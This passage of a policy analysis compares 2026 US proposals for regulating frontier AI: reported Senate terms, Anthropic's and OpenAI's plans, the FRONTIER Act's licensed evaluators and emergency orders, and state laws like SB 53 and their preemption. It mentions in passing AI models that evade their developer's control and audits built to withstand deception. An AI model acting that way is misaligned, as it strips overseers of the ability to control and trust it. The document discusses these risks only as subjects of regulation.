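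Under Cantwell's plan, developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. The reported Senate terms would instead put the burden on the government, which could stop a model it deemed unsafe, so a model of uncertain safety would presumably go on sale. The disadvantage of Cantwell's plan is that a shortage of competent auditors would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

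Cantwell's plan had no legislative text, and she was not involved in negotiating Thune's bill, according to Roll Call. The aide left enforcement for later discussions, but it could include civil or criminal penalties. Cruz had recently said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, which could mean courts or outside assessors.

### Replies to the charge

#### The Senate draft already had outside checks

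A defender of the Senate talks could point out that the reported terms include government auditors and the power to block a release, so a developer would not be the only judge of its own work.

This does not answer the argument about standards, however. The auditors were still only a possibility, and the power to block a model depends on how "unsafe" is defined. If officials had no standard of their own and relied on the developer's results, they would rarely have a basis for blocking a model.

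#### Government testers may lack staff and access

The government had some access to unreleased models, but only by agreement. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI would have needed much more money to examine every frontier model on a deadline. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, which later led to the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI over three years, FedScoop reported. The FRONTIER Act defines the largest developers as those that spend at least $10 billion on AI in the same length of time. Testing a model costs far less than building one, but CAISI would also have had to compete with these companies for staff.

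Private evaluators had similar problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lacked standard features of audits in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposed four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would withstand deception. The shortage of capacity is therefore a reason to phase in mandatory tests and give testers a legal right of access. It does little to justify leaving the tests to developers, since a private evaluator without access has to rely on what the company tells it.

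#### Officials could abuse a power to block models

The best evidence for this worry comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off access for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the administration had forced major models to shut down without public explanation. LawAI called the decision a "de facto licensing regime" and concluded that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework. The government had already found a way to take a model off the market, so leaving that power out of a new law would not have removed it.

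Supporters of mandatory testing shared some of the concern. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, argued in *Check Before Launch* that every frontier model should undergo an independent evaluation before release. But it warned that politicised decisions might let more dangerous models reach the market. Courts are much better at correcting officials who punish a company unfairly than officials who favour one, because a company that wins approval has no reason to sue.

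In another dispute with the government, Anthropic had already won a preliminary injunction. Judge Rita Lin granted it on March 26 over the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The case shows that a judge can protect a company after officials have acted, but not that officials should have to win in court before they can act.

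Anthropic seems to have raised this issue in the Senate talks. The financial news service Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl News account, based on unnamed sources, that the company objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power" and pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks. If so, Anthropic thought the draft required too little disclosure and gave the department too much power. The objection to that power would also explain why Anthropic's own draft bill gave the decision to a court.

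OpenAI's Blueprint avoided the risk of abuse by leaving every release decision to the developer. It did include what the Institute for Security and Technology called a "procurement gate", which would presumably have kept some models out of federal contracts, though other customers could still have bought them.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license evaluators

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides the work between the government, the developers and licensed private firms. Congress would set the overall test that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and each large developer would then write its own framework. The sponsors call the under secretary's rulemaking power "narrow" in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori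 Trahan.

A large developer, meaning one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed its framework. If the bill did nothing more, critics could call it self-policing, because the auditor would mostly be checking whether the company had kept its own promises.

The bill adds a second check for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator with a federal licence, to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. The evaluator would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so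 the developer could not negotiate over a report before the government saw it. The under secretary could also order extra assessments, for example after a serious incident.

To get a licence, an evaluator would submit its proposed tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology. The under secretary would have to find the evaluator independent of the AI industry and its plan adequate. The evaluator would lose its licence if it stopped following the plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose it if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That exception would give evaluators a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

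Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for licensing evaluators instead of writing into law detailed technical standards that would soon be out of date. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likewise thought competition would lead evaluators to improve their methods, and the government could remove those whose work proved unreliable.

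Competition could also encourage the evaluator shopping that Anthropic had warned about, since developers would still choose among the licensed firms. The threat of losing a licence for a bad judgement matters most after something has gone wrong, when a biological weapon might already have been used. Victims would also find it hard to sue, because the bill gives licensed evaluators immunity from claims over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The system would also start slowly, since the largest developers would have up to a year to retain an evaluator after the first suitable one was licensed.

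### Emergency orders and penalties

Most violations of these duties would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or use inside the company, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe with the same casualty and damage figures as Anthropic's draft, so the two texts do not differ on the high threshold that critics attacked in October. They differ partly in how they treat the word "imminent". The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this definition requires the danger to exist now, but the disaster itself could be months away. The press accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no such definition, and a judge might well read "imminent" in the draft in its ordinary sense.

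The secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need written findings, last 90 days and be renewable only on new findings. Anyone who violated an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

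The bill also tries to prevent a repeat of the June episode. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. An official who gave another reason, such as ordinary export policy, might still be able to avoid the procedure.

### The five proposals compared

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a release, and on what proof |
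|---|---|---|---|
| Reported Senate terms | Unsettled; no source identifies who would define "reasonable" precautions | Probably the developer, and possibly government auditors | The government, if it deems a model unsafe; the company could sue. No source gives the proof required |
| OpenAI's Blueprint | Congress sets the duties; developers write their own safety frameworks | CAISI before release, once it is ready; independent auditors every year | The developer alone; CAISI could only recommend changes |
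| Anthropic's draft | Congress, in the law itself; the Commerce Department could not add standards for evaluators or safe models | Evaluators that certify themselves and that the developer may pay | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves a foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets the overall test; an under secretary sets minimum requirements; developers write the frameworks | Yearly auditors for large developers, plus licensed evaluators for the largest | The commerce secretary, first on a preliminary determination and then on written findings; a court reviews final orders |
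| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and independent experts | Developers could not release a model without an independent audit confirming that it met the standards; enforcement undecided |

### An invented case

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A very large developer plans to release a model in two weeks. Its outside tester finds that the model gives a person with some training in biology real help in making a weapon that could kill thousands. The developer disagrees, arguing that the same information is in published research and that its filters would block such requests anyway.

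#### Under the reported Senate terms

Cruz said the bill would cover this danger, but no source specifies whether the tester would have to report the finding to the government. If the tester were a government auditor, the Commerce Department would presumably know at once. If the developer had hired the tester, the department might learn of the finding only by requesting proof of reasonable precautions, and the developer could reply with its own, more favourable results.

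The government could then block the release, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. No source specifies which official would decide whether to block a release, how strong the evidence would have to be or how quickly the official would have to decide. The sources also don't specify whether the model would stay off the market during the court case or how much weight a judge would give the government's technical opinion.

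#### Under Anthropic's draft

The evaluator would have to report the finding to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but only if it considered the risk imminent. The developer would probably argue that the risk was not imminent, because the model was unreleased and a weapon takes time to make. The published accounts describe no other duty to warn the government before the release date if the evaluator agreed.

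If the evaluator did report the risk, the department would have to make its own case to a federal court. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., would decide. Hashim reported that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. The accounts do not specify how the department would get access to the model to gather evidence in time, and they describe no rule that would automatically delay the release while the judge decided. Without an emergency order, the developer could release the model on schedule.

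#### Under the FRONTIER Act

A tester that was the developer's licensed evaluator would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it rejected the developer's argument about published research and concluded both that the safeguards were inadequate and that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The argument would matter because the FRONTIER Act counts help with weapons only if that help is not publicly available.

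The secretary would not have to act on the referral. The bill sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the developer to wait for one. But the secretary could issue a provisional order without going to court. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days after the request to hold it and rule. The secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, but could choose the hearing officer. The order would expire within 45 days, which would leave the secretary five days to issue a final order if both sides used all their time.

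Only then could the developer ask the federal district court in Washington to review the decision. The model would stay blocked during the case unless the court ruled otherwise, and the court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If the secretary let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the developer could lose up to 45 days of sales and could get a court to review the order only on constitutional grounds. But the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

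## Whether federal rules should override state laws

In September 2026, the only American safety laws written specifically for frontier developers were state laws. A Senate bill that overrode them could have left developers with stricter or lighter duties, depending on what Congress put in their place.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have largely the same core provisions. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with large revenues.

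Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models' parameters from theft and decides whether to release a model. With each new model, it must publish a report on the intended uses and the risks it found. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the three laws and found that they differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and audits.

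| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes |
| Regular filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, and developers there must give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

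A developer can comply with SB 53 without revealing much. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which published a framework that describes its practices only in general terms. Illinois's SB 315 lets developers pay their own auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. Bullock therefore worried that audits there would be lax, and he later had the same worry about audits under Anthropic's draft bill.

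### Floors, ceilings and the reported Senate clause

Congress can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines under a floor but would have to drop them under a ceiling.

An override can also be narrow or broad. A narrow one covers only catastrophic risks, so states can still legislate on chatbots for children or bias in hiring software. A broad one covers most rules on how companies build AI models, whatever harm the rules address.

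The Senate clause that Rozen reported would have set a ceiling, probably a narrow one, since it covered only "certain risks". But the aides defined the clause by type of risk, and the state laws don't separate risks that way. SB 53 covers cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control as well as weapons, and a developer addresses them all in one framework.

If the clause had reached only biological and nuclear weapons, California could no longer have made a developer disclose how it tests whether its AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but it could still have required the same disclosure about cyberattacks. Illinois could have required an audit of only part of a framework. Developers would have had a new federal duty and most of their old state duties, so supporters of an override would not have gotten the single standard they want. If the clause had covered catastrophic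 risks in general, it would have displaced nearly everything in the three laws except perhaps the ownership filings and some of the whistleblower protections.

### The three-year override in the June draft

In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a much broader override, a moratorium on state AI laws that Cruz had tried to put into a budget bill (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The moratorium would originally have lasted ten years, and it offered almost no federal rules in return.

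Obernolte and Trahan proposed a different compromise in their June discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a ban on any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included training a model, testing it before release and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud or negligence, and regulate what happened after release.

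The override and the section on independent audits would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress failed to act, states would have regained their powers and the federal audits would have ended, so both sides would have had something to lose, which may have been the purpose.

Trahan's office avoided the word "preempt" for the three frontier laws. Its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" them, but would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft's text made no such distinction. "Federalize" was accurate in one respect, since state attorneys general could have enforced the federal duties, but state legislatures could not have changed them.

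The ban's reach was unclear. Bullock said that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and expected judges to consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which states could not do. By the same reasoning, the draft might have overridden a chatbot law that a company could obey only by retraining its model, even if the law mentioned only the finished product. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

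Critics objected to the breadth of the override and the idea of a ceiling. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, called the override an "incredibly broad preemption regime" in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the override would turn the floor set by state laws into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". In his view, the draft failed to do this because states had done more on child safety and consumer protection.

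Some conservatives objected too. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

By the time Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, they had replaced the ban on regulating development with a ban on states imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and assessments, and incident reporting. The bill expressly left states free to protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

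The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) says that the override "matches" the functions the bill gives to the federal government, and that it targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. State attorneys general could sue for penalties under the federal law, but a federal suit over the same violations would pause their suits.

This was close to what Bullock had called "one-to-one" preemption, in which states give up only the kinds of rules that Congress replaces. Bullock had predicted that most of the AI safety community would support or at least accept a bill that clearly did this, but ARI did not accept the bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed some of the revisions but made three objections to the new clause.

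The first was that the override would take effect immediately, while the market for licensed evaluators would take years to develop. He is supported by the bill's text, which would also give developers up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. SB 53's requirement to publish a framework could therefore lapse months before a federal one replaced it. Congress could easily fix this by delaying the override until the federal duties began.

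Carson also feared that courts would apply the clause to non-catastrophic harms, such as those to patients and consumers. The incident-reporting section gives some support for this concern because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without saying how serious they must be. A state might therefore be unable to require a developer to report harm to patients from a diagnostic model.

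His last objection was that the override no longer had an end date. The sponsors had narrowed the clause but made it permanent, and it is not obvious that states are better off. A permanent override is especially risky when it covers more companies than the federal rules do. The FRONTIER Act places duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but it would stop states from imposing duties on any AI developer in the three areas. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, neither the states nor the under secretary could extend such duties to those models unless Congress amended the law.

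The word "new" was also ambiguous. A company could argue that every state duty beyond the federal ones is new, and a state could reply that SB 53 is not new because it predates the federal law. The sponsors' summary supports the company's reading, but judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a summary of it.

### The case for an override

Industry's most common argument for an override is about cost. The Washington Examiner reported that many companies favour one because they don't want to comply with a complicated patchwork of rules. The Cato Institute agrees. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response to Cantwell's October framework, says a federal law must be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

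Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative think tank, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that differing state rules burden small businesses most, according to the institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*. He recommended the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a model because it stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress kept extending that ban and made it permanent in 2016, so a three-year limit may not keep a federal ban on state laws temporary.

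The cost argument is weak for the three frontier laws. Their main duties fall on a few very large companies and are nearly identical, so a developer can write one framework for all three states and report every incident by the shortest deadline. *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, by Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, called the costs "a rounding error" for companies of that size. Small businesses have more reason to worry about state laws on hiring software or automated decisions, which a narrow override would leave in place.

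A second argument is that one state should not govern the whole country. The Cato Institute considers AI "an inherently federal issue" because it is almost always part of interstate commerce. An article in Lawfare argued that a developer can't train a separate model for each state, so if California regulates training, people in every other state get a model built to California's rules without having voted for the legislators who wrote them.

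This objection has less force against the three frontier laws because they mostly require developers to disclose, report and, in Illinois, submit to audits. Texas loses nothing when a Texan reads a framework published under SB 53. The objection would be strong against laws that told developers how to train, because two states could make incompatible demands that no model could satisfy.

Bullock gave a better reason for federal rules. He said the Commerce Department can write and administer technical regulations that no state agency could manage. A federal agency could have required xAI to publish a more informative framework, for example. This supports a strong federal law, but Congress could pass one without overriding state laws. The override was mainly a concession to win Republican votes. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override before Trahan agreed.

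### The case against an override

Opponents fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. The published texts weaken this argument. Bullock considered the June draft's federal duties better than all three state laws, because licensed evaluators would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate and an agency could set minimum standards. The fear was better founded for the Senate draft, because "reasonable" precautions were still undefined and nobody outside the talks could say whether the federal duty was better than the state duties it would displace.

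Bullock still judged the June draft "net-negative" as written, mainly because it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. SB 53 and its successors were meant as a beginning. As models become more dangerous, states will probably pass rules that were politically impossible in 2026, and they have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. A federal ceiling could therefore keep rules designed for 2026 models in place long after they had stopped being adequate.

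The same argument applies to the FRONTIER Act, though with less force. The under secretary would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could tighten them without Congress, but whether that happened would depend on who held the office. States could partly make up for an under secretary who did nothing, and the override would prevent that.

Opponents also worry that a federal law would replace state rules that already work with federal ones that might not. SB 53 was in force while the senators were negotiating. A federal law would need regulations and staff, and would probably face several years of lawsuits, before it worked as intended. The FRONTIER Act has no provision to keep the state laws in force in the meantime.

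### Where the companies and safety groups stood

The safety coalition that wrote to the Senate on September 16 wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed. This was a firmer position than ARI had taken in July, when better drafting could have met most of Carson's objections to the FRONTIER Act. Bullock was willing to bar stricter state laws on a narrow set of issues in return for strong federal rules, so people who worried about catastrophic risk did not all agree on whether federal rules should override state laws.

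Anthropic's position was close to Bullock's in principle, because it too would accept only a narrow override of state laws in return for strong federal rules. Its draft bill covered the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act, so Anthropic and the House sponsors disagreed more about what should replace state laws than about which ones to override. Anthropic later promised to revise the bill's override clause.

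OpenAI also supported barring states from setting stricter frontier safety rules than the federal ones once a "comprehensive federal framework" was in place, as it had written in June. This condition is easier to meet than Anthropic's, because a framework can be comprehensive without being strict.

No named trade association has commented publicly on the Senate clause. The Washington Examiner reported in June that industry groups were among the opponents of the Great American AI Act, even though it contained the kind of override that many companies wanted. Some of these groups evidently thought the override was not worth accepting the federal duties.

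### Whether OpenAI's two positions are consistent

In his September 9 post, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. He also wrote that the country "badly" needed national standards. These positions are compatible if the state laws are steps toward a federal law, which is the idea behind reverse federalism.

The difficulty comes from another sentence in the post, "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". Lehane was writing about states that copy one another's laws before Congress acts, and he did not explain what they could do afterwards. A federal floor would let them continue to tighten their requirements, while the ceiling that OpenAI had endorsed in June would let only the federal government update the rules.

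Lehane also asked for national regulation that "can evolve as the technology does". OpenAI could support a ceiling without freezing requirements if a federal agency had the power and the will to strengthen them. The FRONTIER Act would give an agency some of that power. The reported Senate terms included no such rulemaking power, so if the senators had passed them as Reuters described, requirements might well have frozen, and OpenAI would have had to choose between its two principles.

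OpenAI's record in the states gives some idea of what it would choose. It first supported laws that closely resembled one another, which suggests that it valued uniformity most. But in September it endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which go beyond what those laws had in common. This shows that it was willing to let a state move ahead of the others, at least for a time.

OpenAI has less to lose by supporting such laws if it expects Congress to override them. It would have shown a stronger commitment to the states by asking Congress for a minimum standard that states could exceed, but neither its June agenda nor Lehane's September post included that request.

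## Why the talks stalled and whether company support counted

On September 15, the day after Semafor named OpenAI as the talks' main supporter, Thune told reporters that he and Klobuchar were still working on what he thought was the "right approach", but that it remained to be seen whether his bill would get "any traction". His deputy, the Republican whip John Barrasso of Wyoming, said he did not expect a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both remarks. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

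### From a closing window to a standstill

Everett and Gold reported on September 16 that the window before the midterms was "essentially shut," but that a few senators were still trying to act. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent that day for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill quickly, but any senator can block it by objecting. Kennedy thought his idea was the only workable one in the near term. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably in the lame-duck session too.

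The Senate began its last week of work before the election on September 28. By then the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed to Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz still wanted to move forward and said he was frustrated that, without bipartisan agreement, "any markup would have to be during a lame duck".

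Aides told Roll Call that the new bill built on AI legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. That was probably the Thune-Klobuchar bill that Cantwell later listed among those stuck in the lame-duck session of 2024.

### The short calendar

Barrasso blamed the tight timetable and the Senate's other priorities. But the Senate could still pass bills that nobody opposed. On October 1, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed.

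The calendar therefore mattered mainly because senators disagreed. Thune could have set aside floor time for a contested bill and let opponents offer amendments if he had months, but with only days left, one determined opponent could delay the bill until there was no time to pass it. The negotiators also had time earlier in the year, since Cruz was planning a markup in June and Klobuchar promised a bill in July.

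### Disagreement between and within the parties

Cruz did not say which provision kept the two sides from agreeing. The best public clue is Cantwell's position, since the committee's Democrats might have followed her. She opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. In a Senate floor speech on September 15, she called for strong federal standards and independent testing, and urged colleagues to stop saying "the industry can do what it wants". She was outside the negotiations, so Klobuchar would have had to win her over separately.

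Democrats also had other bills to support. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI, but some of his colleagues disliked her bill with Obernolte because it would override state laws. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control, and Solender reported that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a kill switch and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

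All three bills had sponsors from both parties, so lawmakers were able to cooperate on AI. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found a broader willingness to regulate than before, but no quick path to a law. Part of the difficulty was that the sponsors had chosen different departments and given them different powers. A senator who wanted the Energy Department to do the testing had little reason to accept a weaker Commerce Department version in September.

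Republicans did not agree among themselves either. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected Trump's dismissal of the danger but still wanted regulation to start with the industry. Companies would work out how to regulate themselves and what penalties they needed, and Congress could then "codify some of them". The reported Senate terms went well beyond his proposal.

### Trump and Johnson

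President Trump wrote on social media that fears about AI were a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". On September 14 he added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The same day, Thune told reporters that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

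Trump was partly right about existing powers. The Commerce Department's export controls had taken two Anthropic models off the market in June. But export controls do not make developers test their models or show officials the results, the requirements Klobuchar stressed in the Senate bill. Prosecutors usually act after a crime, and a president can decide not to use existing powers.

Nine days later, Thune was more hopeful about the president's views. He said in an interview that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune spoke on the record and dealt with Trump regularly, so his judgement deserves some weight. But he also had a reason to sound optimistic, because Democrats were unlikely to make painful concessions for a bill they expected Trump to veto. The negotiators did not produce a bill for Trump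 to sign or reject, so Congress never found out which account was right.

Johnson was an obstacle in the House. He recommended self-policing, which sceptics feared the Senate talks would lead to by accident. He told CNN on September 13 that he preferred a "partnership" with AI companies, and explained two days later, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He added that companies could slow down if they wanted to and did not need the government to tell them.

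Johnson also warned that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, though none of the reported Senate terms amounted to one. His views mattered because a Speaker can usually keep a bill off the House floor. He said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House, which suggests he expected to deal with the problem by talking to the companies.

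### The election and the position in December

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but their majority would begin only in January, so Cruz could still call a markup until then. By early December there were no reports of a published text, a markup or a new sponsor for the Senate bill. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress, so unless Congress acted before then, the senators and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to start again.

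The three negotiators would also lose much of their influence. Thune would no longer control the Senate's agenda, Cruz would no longer control the committee's, and Klobuchar might not be in the Senate. Cantwell, who might have obstructed an agreement in September, was next in line to chair the committee, so an agreement would then need her active support. Her October plan was stricter than the reported Senate terms.

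Some Democrats wanted to move at once. On November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he called for a "day-one plan" to support outside evaluators, reduce cyber and biological risks and hold companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, but did not mention overriding state laws or giving the government power to block releases. The next day the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how to proceed.

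Others objected to waiting until January, which Brian Schatz of Hawaii called "absolutely indefensible" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Schatz was responding to an Axios report, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely. Mark Kelly of Arizona demanded independent examiners inside the companies "now", and Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development. The reported Senate terms dealt with precautions and releases, so they would not have met Sanders's demand or stopped a company from using a dangerous model internally to build the next one.

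Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. Even then they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and, if every senator voted, 67 votes in the Senate, including 11 Republicans. The election ended Johnson's control of the House floor and gave Democrats the agenda in both chambers, but Trump could still veto a bill. Some Republicans would probably still ask that it override state laws in return for their votes.

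Voters had given Congress a reason to act on AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cited exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined two subjects, the result does not show how many voters cared about testing frontier models. The September talks were as private as the meetings Schumer held for senators in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg, who work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted the new Senate leader to avoid such meetings.

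### How the companies adjusted

Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, wrote on October 2 that industry leaders were already bracing for a Democratic Congress before the midterm elections, despite their warm welcome at the White House. Companies that pushed loudly for regulation risked annoying Trump, who rejected new rules. But Democrats wanted stricter rules, and companies that relied on Trump's protection could have few allies among them in January.

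OpenAI is not known to have changed its requests in response to the election. Its clearest move towards a Democratic proposal came seven weeks earlier, on September 15, when Lehane supported the audits in Trahan's bill. Lehane had asked Congress to act before it adjourned, and by December that was unlikely. OpenAI also still held its June position on state laws, which Cantwell would be less likely to accept than Cruz.

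Anthropic's public position changed more. It promised to narrow the override in its leaked draft, and Amodei's November outline returned to the embedded evaluators and slower pace he had proposed in his September essay. Kelly had called for examiners and Hickenlooper had suggested a ban earlier in November. Amodei's ideas closely resembled theirs, but he had raised them first, so he was not simply copying the winning party. The election may have persuaded him that Congress would listen to ideas that the October draft had largely left out.

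### Whether OpenAI's support counted

OpenAI's support could have helped the talks by reassuring Republicans, who Roll Call reported had emphasised the need for industry involvement in any federal standard. Cruz and Thune could have pointed to a leading developer that wanted binding rules. The timing also fits, since OpenAI emailed congressional offices on September 9 and Gold reported new momentum the next day.

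However, Semafor's unnamed sources mainly credited Coxon's resignation for that momentum, and the senators had been working on a bill since at least July. None of the three is known to have said publicly that OpenAI kept the talks going. The phrase "most supportive" described the company's attitude, not its effect. OpenAI's support also did not prevent the standstill two weeks later.

OpenAI's enthusiasm may also have made Democrats and safety groups more suspicious. They had reasons to distrust the company, which senators were questioning about the Hugging Face breach that same week. But Gold and Wu attributed the sceptics' concern to the risk that the negotiations would lead to self-policing, not to OpenAI's backing. Cantwell had also posted her objections on September 9, the day of Lehane's post and five days before Semafor ranked OpenAI first. She would probably have opposed a weak bill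 whoever supported it.

The third explanation, that the senators and the White House decided the outcome, has better evidence, much of it on the record. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement, Barrasso saw no path to a vote, and Trump and Johnson both rejected new mandates. The disagreement in the Senate was the immediate cause, because it stopped the bill before Trump or Johnson had to act on it. Their opposition may have contributed by making a compromise seem less worthwhile, but neither Cruz nor Klobuchar is known to have given that as the reason.

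The executives' September 12 call for a slower pace also did little to help. Johnson took their willingness to slow down as a reason for the government to leave them alone. A company that wants a law has to explain why its own promises are not enough. Lehane had tried to do so on September 9, but Johnson was not persuaded.

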